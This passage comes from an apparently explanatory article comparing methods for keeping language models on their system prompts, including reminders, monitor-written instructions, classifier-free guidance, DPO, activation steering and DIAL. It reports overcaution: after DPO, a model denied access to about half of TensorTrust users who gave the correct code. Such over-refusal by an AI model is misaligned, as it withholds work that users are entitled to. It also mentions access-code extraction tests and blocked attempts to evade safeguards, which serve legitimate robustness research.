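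The full persona worked better than the short reminder overall, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for either version of the student alone. For the student with occasional symptoms, the short reminder had no clear effect, possibly because the model still had to find the relevant description, which appeared much earlier in the text. But the full persona takes more space. Ten copies of a 35,000-token system prompt would fill about a third of a one-million-token context window if they all stayed in the conversation.

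A smaller study found no benefit from repetition. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs, each in three conversations of 12 turns. Periodic reminders to stay grounded lowered the model's endorsement of these beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. But the reminders did no better than a safety persona given only once (a 0.03-point difference). With so few simulated users, the study could have missed a modest benefit, or the conversations may have been too short for the single instruction to lose its effect.

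### Having a second model write the reminder

The monitor in the trial by Leins and colleagues combined steering by an auxiliary model with steering by prompt. Judge models scored the conversation, and the monitor turned the scores into written instructions for the base model. For each instruction, the monitor received the persona, the last four messages, and a table with the target and current score for each symptom. If the student no longer seemed restless, the monitor could instruct the base model to show restlessness in a way that fit her story.

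For the parcel bot, a monitor could check each reply against the company's rules. After two replies with relationship advice, it might write, "Acknowledge the customer's worry briefly, then return to the delivery." Unlike a classifier that blocks answers, this lets the conversation continue. A classifier that triggers a fixed reminder would be cheaper. In the trial, though, fixed reminders didn't work better when they were triggered by detected drift, so the benefit probably came from what the monitor wrote.

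The 87% figure probably overstates what a company could expect. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges later scored, so it may have led the model to display those symptoms without making the portrayal more faithful in other ways. Leins and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. The monitor also had recent messages and scores that the other conditions lacked, so the results don't show which of these made the difference.

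The evaluation was also automated. The four models that played the student also served as judges, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the friend and wrote the monitor's instructions. The judges agreed closely with each other, but no human checked their ratings. The target scores came from the judges' ratings of the first four messages, two of which were the student's. If the model had misplayed the persona from the start, the monitor would have preserved the mistake. The trial covered only one scenario and one kind of persona.

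### Amplifying the system prompt

Classifier-free guidance strengthens a prompt without adding text to the conversation. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. If c is the system prompt, s the rest of the text and v a candidate token, the steered probability is

P_γ(v) ∝ P(v | s) · [P(v | s, c) / P(v | s)]^γ.

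The software starts from the logit without the system prompt and adds γ times the change that the prompt causes. The prompt has no effect when γ = 0, its normal effect when γ = 1, and a stronger effect when γ is greater than 1.

Suppose a customer asks the parcel bot for relationship advice, and the only candidates for the first token are "Talk", which begins the advice, and "Sorry", which begins a refusal. Without the system prompt, "Sorry" has a probability of 10%, and with it 60%. The prompt therefore multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by 13.5, and guidance multiplies them by 13.5^γ:

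| γ | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 85% |
| 2 | 95% |

The name comes from Bayes' rule, which makes the ratio in the formula proportional to P(c | s, v), the probability of the instruction given the text so far and the candidate token. The formula therefore matches the one for guided decoding with a classifier, except that the base model's own predictions replace the classifier.

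Guidance can make rare tokens too likely. If the prompt raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, γ = 2 raises it by another factor of 100, to about 1% before rescaling. Mu and colleagues therefore excluded tokens to which the model gave too low a probability. Guidance also has little effect once a model has drifted so far that its predictions are nearly the same with and without the system prompt.

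Mu and colleagues tested guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta trained to follow instructions. They also tried double-checking, in which the model receives its own reply and edits it to fit the system prompt better. The table gives the percentage of cases passed. The guidance results use the best setting for each test, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| Test | Unchanged | Double-checking | Guidance |
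|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 47.3 | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Distractor cases | 61.9 | 69.8 | 78.8 |
| System-Rules | 54.9 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| TensorTrust | 55.5 | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| System-IFEval | 66.2 | 70.4 | 77.2 |

Guidance improved every score, while double-checking made two worse. Mu and colleagues write that guidance did little on System-Rules, but their table shows a 9-point gain. Guidance helped most on the distractor cases, where examples of an unrelated task draw the model away from its system prompt, so it could plausibly reduce drift, though they didn't test it in long, ordinary conversations.

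### Training on good and bad answers

Mu and colleagues also trained the same model to follow system prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning on their mixture of about 151,000 examples and direct preference optimization (DPO) on roughly 30,000 pairs of answers. DPO trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In about a third of the pairs, the better answer came from GPT-4o and the worse one from a small model that often ignored the system prompt. In another third, the worse answer followed a different system prompt.

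| Test | Unchanged | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both | Both, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 47.3 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Distractor cases | 61.9 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| System-Rules | 54.9 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| TensorTrust | 55.5 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| System-IFEval | 66.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

Neither kind of training was enough by itself. Fine-tuning on good examples halved the score on the distractor cases, while DPO alone lowered the score on TensorTrust, which tests whether a model protects an access code. Together they raised all five scores and put this small model ahead of GPT-4o mini on every test. Adding guidance after both kinds of training raised scores by only another 1 to 3 points.

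Bad examples may help because a model can often imitate a good answer using only the user's message. When two answers suit the same message but only one follows the system prompt, the model has to use the system prompt to tell them apart.

The gains on the handwritten and distractor cases may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4o wrote many of the preferred answers and also judged these tests. System-IFEval doesn't have this problem, since a program checks its answers, and the score there still rose by almost 18 points.

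Preference training can also make a model too restrictive. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model granted access to 84.5% of the TensorTrust users who gave the correct code, but after DPO it granted access to only 49.0%. It resisted more attempts to gain access without the code, but it also revealed the code more often. A company that trains its own model therefore has to test permitted requests as well as forbidden ones.

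Mu and colleagues tried to help the model distinguish the system prompt from other text by adding labels inside the network that marked each token's source. The effects were small and inconsistent, and the labels prevented them from using fast software to run the model.

### Prompts compared with activation steering

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares prompts with activation steering on the same tasks. The model has to answer a request while expressing a given concept, such as a Shakespearean style. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the request, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these scores, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5, for example, have a harmonic mean of 1.0 but an ordinary average of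 1.5. An answer that ignores the concept completely gets an overall score of zero.

*DIAL* (2026) reports results for many methods on this benchmark, some from earlier papers, and adds a new method. The underlying model is an instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B, so prompts are more likely to work here than in the tests by An and colleagues, who used Llama models without instruction training.

| Method | Overall score |
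|---|---|
| Strengthening a feature found by a sparse autoencoder | 0.19 |
| Adding the average difference in activations | 0.32 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights for each concept | 0.60 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to the activations for each concept | 0.78 |
| FLAS, one trained network for all concepts | 1.00 |
| Prompt | 1.05 |
| DIAL | 1.06 |
| Prompt and DIAL together | 1.20 |

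A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, which researchers hope correspond to concepts. Steering with one did far worse than a prompt, as did steering with the simple average difference. The stronger trained methods roughly matched the prompt, and only the combination of prompt and DIAL clearly beat it. On a separate set of 100 concepts, classifier-free guidance scored 1.12, between the prompt (1.06) and the combination (1.22).

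These tests use single answers of at most 128 tokens, so they measure how well each method works at the start of a conversation. The results also depend on which model judges the answers. When Phi-4-14B was the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, a version of FLAS did better than DIAL on a smaller Gemma model.

### How DIAL works

DIAL trains a small network, the adapter, to produce nearly the same effect as classifier-free guidance in a single run of the model. The base model's weights don't change. Training works like this:

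1. The software picks a request, an instruction and a strength α between 0.5 and 2, which has the same role as γ above.
2. The base model writes an answer to the request while the adapter changes its activations. The adapter receives the instruction, but the base model doesn't.
3. For each token of this answer, the software calculates the probabilities that classifier-free guidance would have given at strength α.
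4. It adjusts the adapter to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to these.

Training the adapter requires only instructions and requests, not human-labeled answers. For each token, the adapter uses the instruction and the most recent activations to calculate a direction and a threshold. If the current activation falls below the threshold in that direction, the adapter raises it to the threshold and may also adjust the activation's length. Activation capping makes the same kind of change, but with a fixed direction and threshold.

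The adapter has 20.6 million parameters and took about four hours to train on one GPU. It slowed text generation by 1% to 4% in the faster of two software setups. Guidance slowed generation by 14% with one request at a time and by 59% with 256 at once, because it runs the model twice for every token.

The strength α lets a developer choose how strongly an instruction applies, which is hard to do in words. In one example, Gemma's answer to a question about vaccines was 227 words long. It was 40 words with "Keep it short" in the prompt, and 144 with DIAL at a strength of 0.5. Asking for a certain level of compliance in the prompt did not reliably control the concepts on AxBench.

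DIAL was less effective for exact requirements, such as a particular format or a list of keywords. The next table shows the percentage of 541 prompts for which a program found that the model met every requirement. This version of DIAL was trained on a wider range of instructions. Its strength was 2 when used alone and 1 when used with a prompt, and the strength of guidance was 1.5.

| Base model | Prompt | DIAL alone | Prompt and DIAL | Guidance |
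|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 53.8 | 76.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 47.5 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 57.1 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

A prompt alone beat DIAL alone for every model, usually by about 20 points. Adding DIAL to the prompt produced a statistically significant gain for Gemma, Phi and Ministral. DIAL helped most where the prompt alone did worst, and slightly hurt the model that already followed its prompt best. This fits the small gains that Mu and colleagues saw after training. The comparison may somewhat favor DIAL because 376 of the test requests also appeared in its training data, although without the same instructions.

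### The same methods over ten turns

*DIAL* also compares these methods in ten-turn conversations, where each turn was a new request from AxBench. The concept appeared only in the user's first message in one version of the test, and in every turn in the other. A LoRA with the same kind of training as DIAL read the concept from a line of text at the start of its reply. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

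| Method | Given once, turn 1 | Given once, turn 2 | Given once, turn 10 | Given every turn, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with prompt) |

Without any steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so by then the prompt and the LoRA had almost no effect if the concept had appeared only once. Repeating the prompt mattered more than the choice of method. The overall score also counts fluency and following the request. At turn 10, repeating the prompt raised its overall score from 0.25 to 1.34, while DIAL without a repeated prompt scored 0.75.

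The version with a single mention favors DIAL, because the adapter still receives the concept for every token, while the prompt appears only in the first message. The model may also have treated the instruction as applying only to the first request, since it was attached to that request. The sharp fall between the first and second turns fits this explanation better than gradual drift. The effect might have lasted longer with a system prompt that explicitly covered the whole conversation.

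Training on longer conversations almost removed the decline. Half of the training requests followed one to four unrelated turns. The adapter then kept an overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten turns, about as high as a prompt repeated in every turn. This training took 12 hours instead of four on one processor. When the concept appeared only once, the LoRA still lost it after similar training.

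This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that models drift partly because their training examples are short and their conversations are long. Leins and colleagues cite similar evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning over several turns to reduce inconsistency in simulated personas by over 55%. Ten turns is short compared with the trading simulations, though, and the concepts were simpler than a company's list of rules.

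### Choosing between candidate sentences

Activation steering can make text less coherent, because it pushes the model into internal states that ordinary text rarely produces. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) avoids this by using activations only to choose between sentences. The model writes several candidates for each next sentence, and a probe uses each candidate's activations to predict how likely the finished answer is to show a certain behavior. The software keeps the candidate with the highest prediction if the goal is to encourage the behavior, or the lowest if the goal is to suppress it. This resembles guided decoding with a value function, but it selects whole sentences instead of tokens.

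To train the probe, the researchers had the model finish each partial answer ten times and counted how often the behavior appeared. Simple probes predicted the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behavior was already visible, did much worse early in the model's reasoning. Since the usual steering vectors also come from finished answers, they may point toward signs of a behavior instead of the decision that leads to it.

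One test used online posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sided with these people in 69.7% of cases without steering and in 13.8% when the software chose sentences that made siding with them less likely. The second figure excludes the 8% of steered answers that didn't have the required format.

For this model, choosing sentences worked about as well as activation steering at settings that left at least 90% of answers usable. Activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 comparisons, while choosing sentences raised it in only one. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering had a stronger effect on three of six behaviors but broke almost all answers on the other three. Choosing sentences worked on all six to some degree, but it requires writing every sentence several times.

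### Which method to choose

A company that can only send text to its supplier's model has good reason to repeat the full instructions on a fixed schedule, because this needs no monitoring and Leins and colleagues tested it on current commercial models. A company that runs its own model can gain more from preference training, and can then test whether guidance or an adapter adds anything. The results in the table come from different tasks and models, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

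| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text input | Tokens in the context window | Matches the best trained steering on AxBench | Weakens in long conversations |
| Repeating the full prompt | Text input | The prompt's length each time | Slows drift by 35–38% | Effect fades within a few messages |
| Instructions from a monitor | Text input | Calls to judges and a monitor | Slows drift by 87% | May only improve what the monitor measures |
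| Classifier-free guidance | Next-token probabilities | Second run of the model per token | Distractor cases: 62% to 79% passed | Little gain if the model already follows its prompt well |
| Guided decoding | Next-token probabilities | Runs of the auxiliary model | DExperts: openings with a toxic continuation cut from 52% to 13% | Less fluent text at high strength |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | Weights | Training data and a training run | Handwritten cases: 47% to 67% passed | Can block permitted requests |
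| Adding an average difference in activations | Activations | Almost none | Stronger than choosing sentences on three of six behaviors in gpt-oss-20b | Can make answers incoherent |
| Choosing sentences with a probe | Activations | Several candidates per sentence | Siding with people in the wrong: 70% to 14% | Depends on an imperfect prediction |
| DIAL | Activations | Training an adapter, then 1–4% slower | Steady over ten turns after training on longer conversations | Worse than a prompt at exact requirements |
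| Blocking classifier | Finished text | Checking each answer | Over 95% of automated attempts to evade safeguards blocked | Can stop an answer but not improve it |
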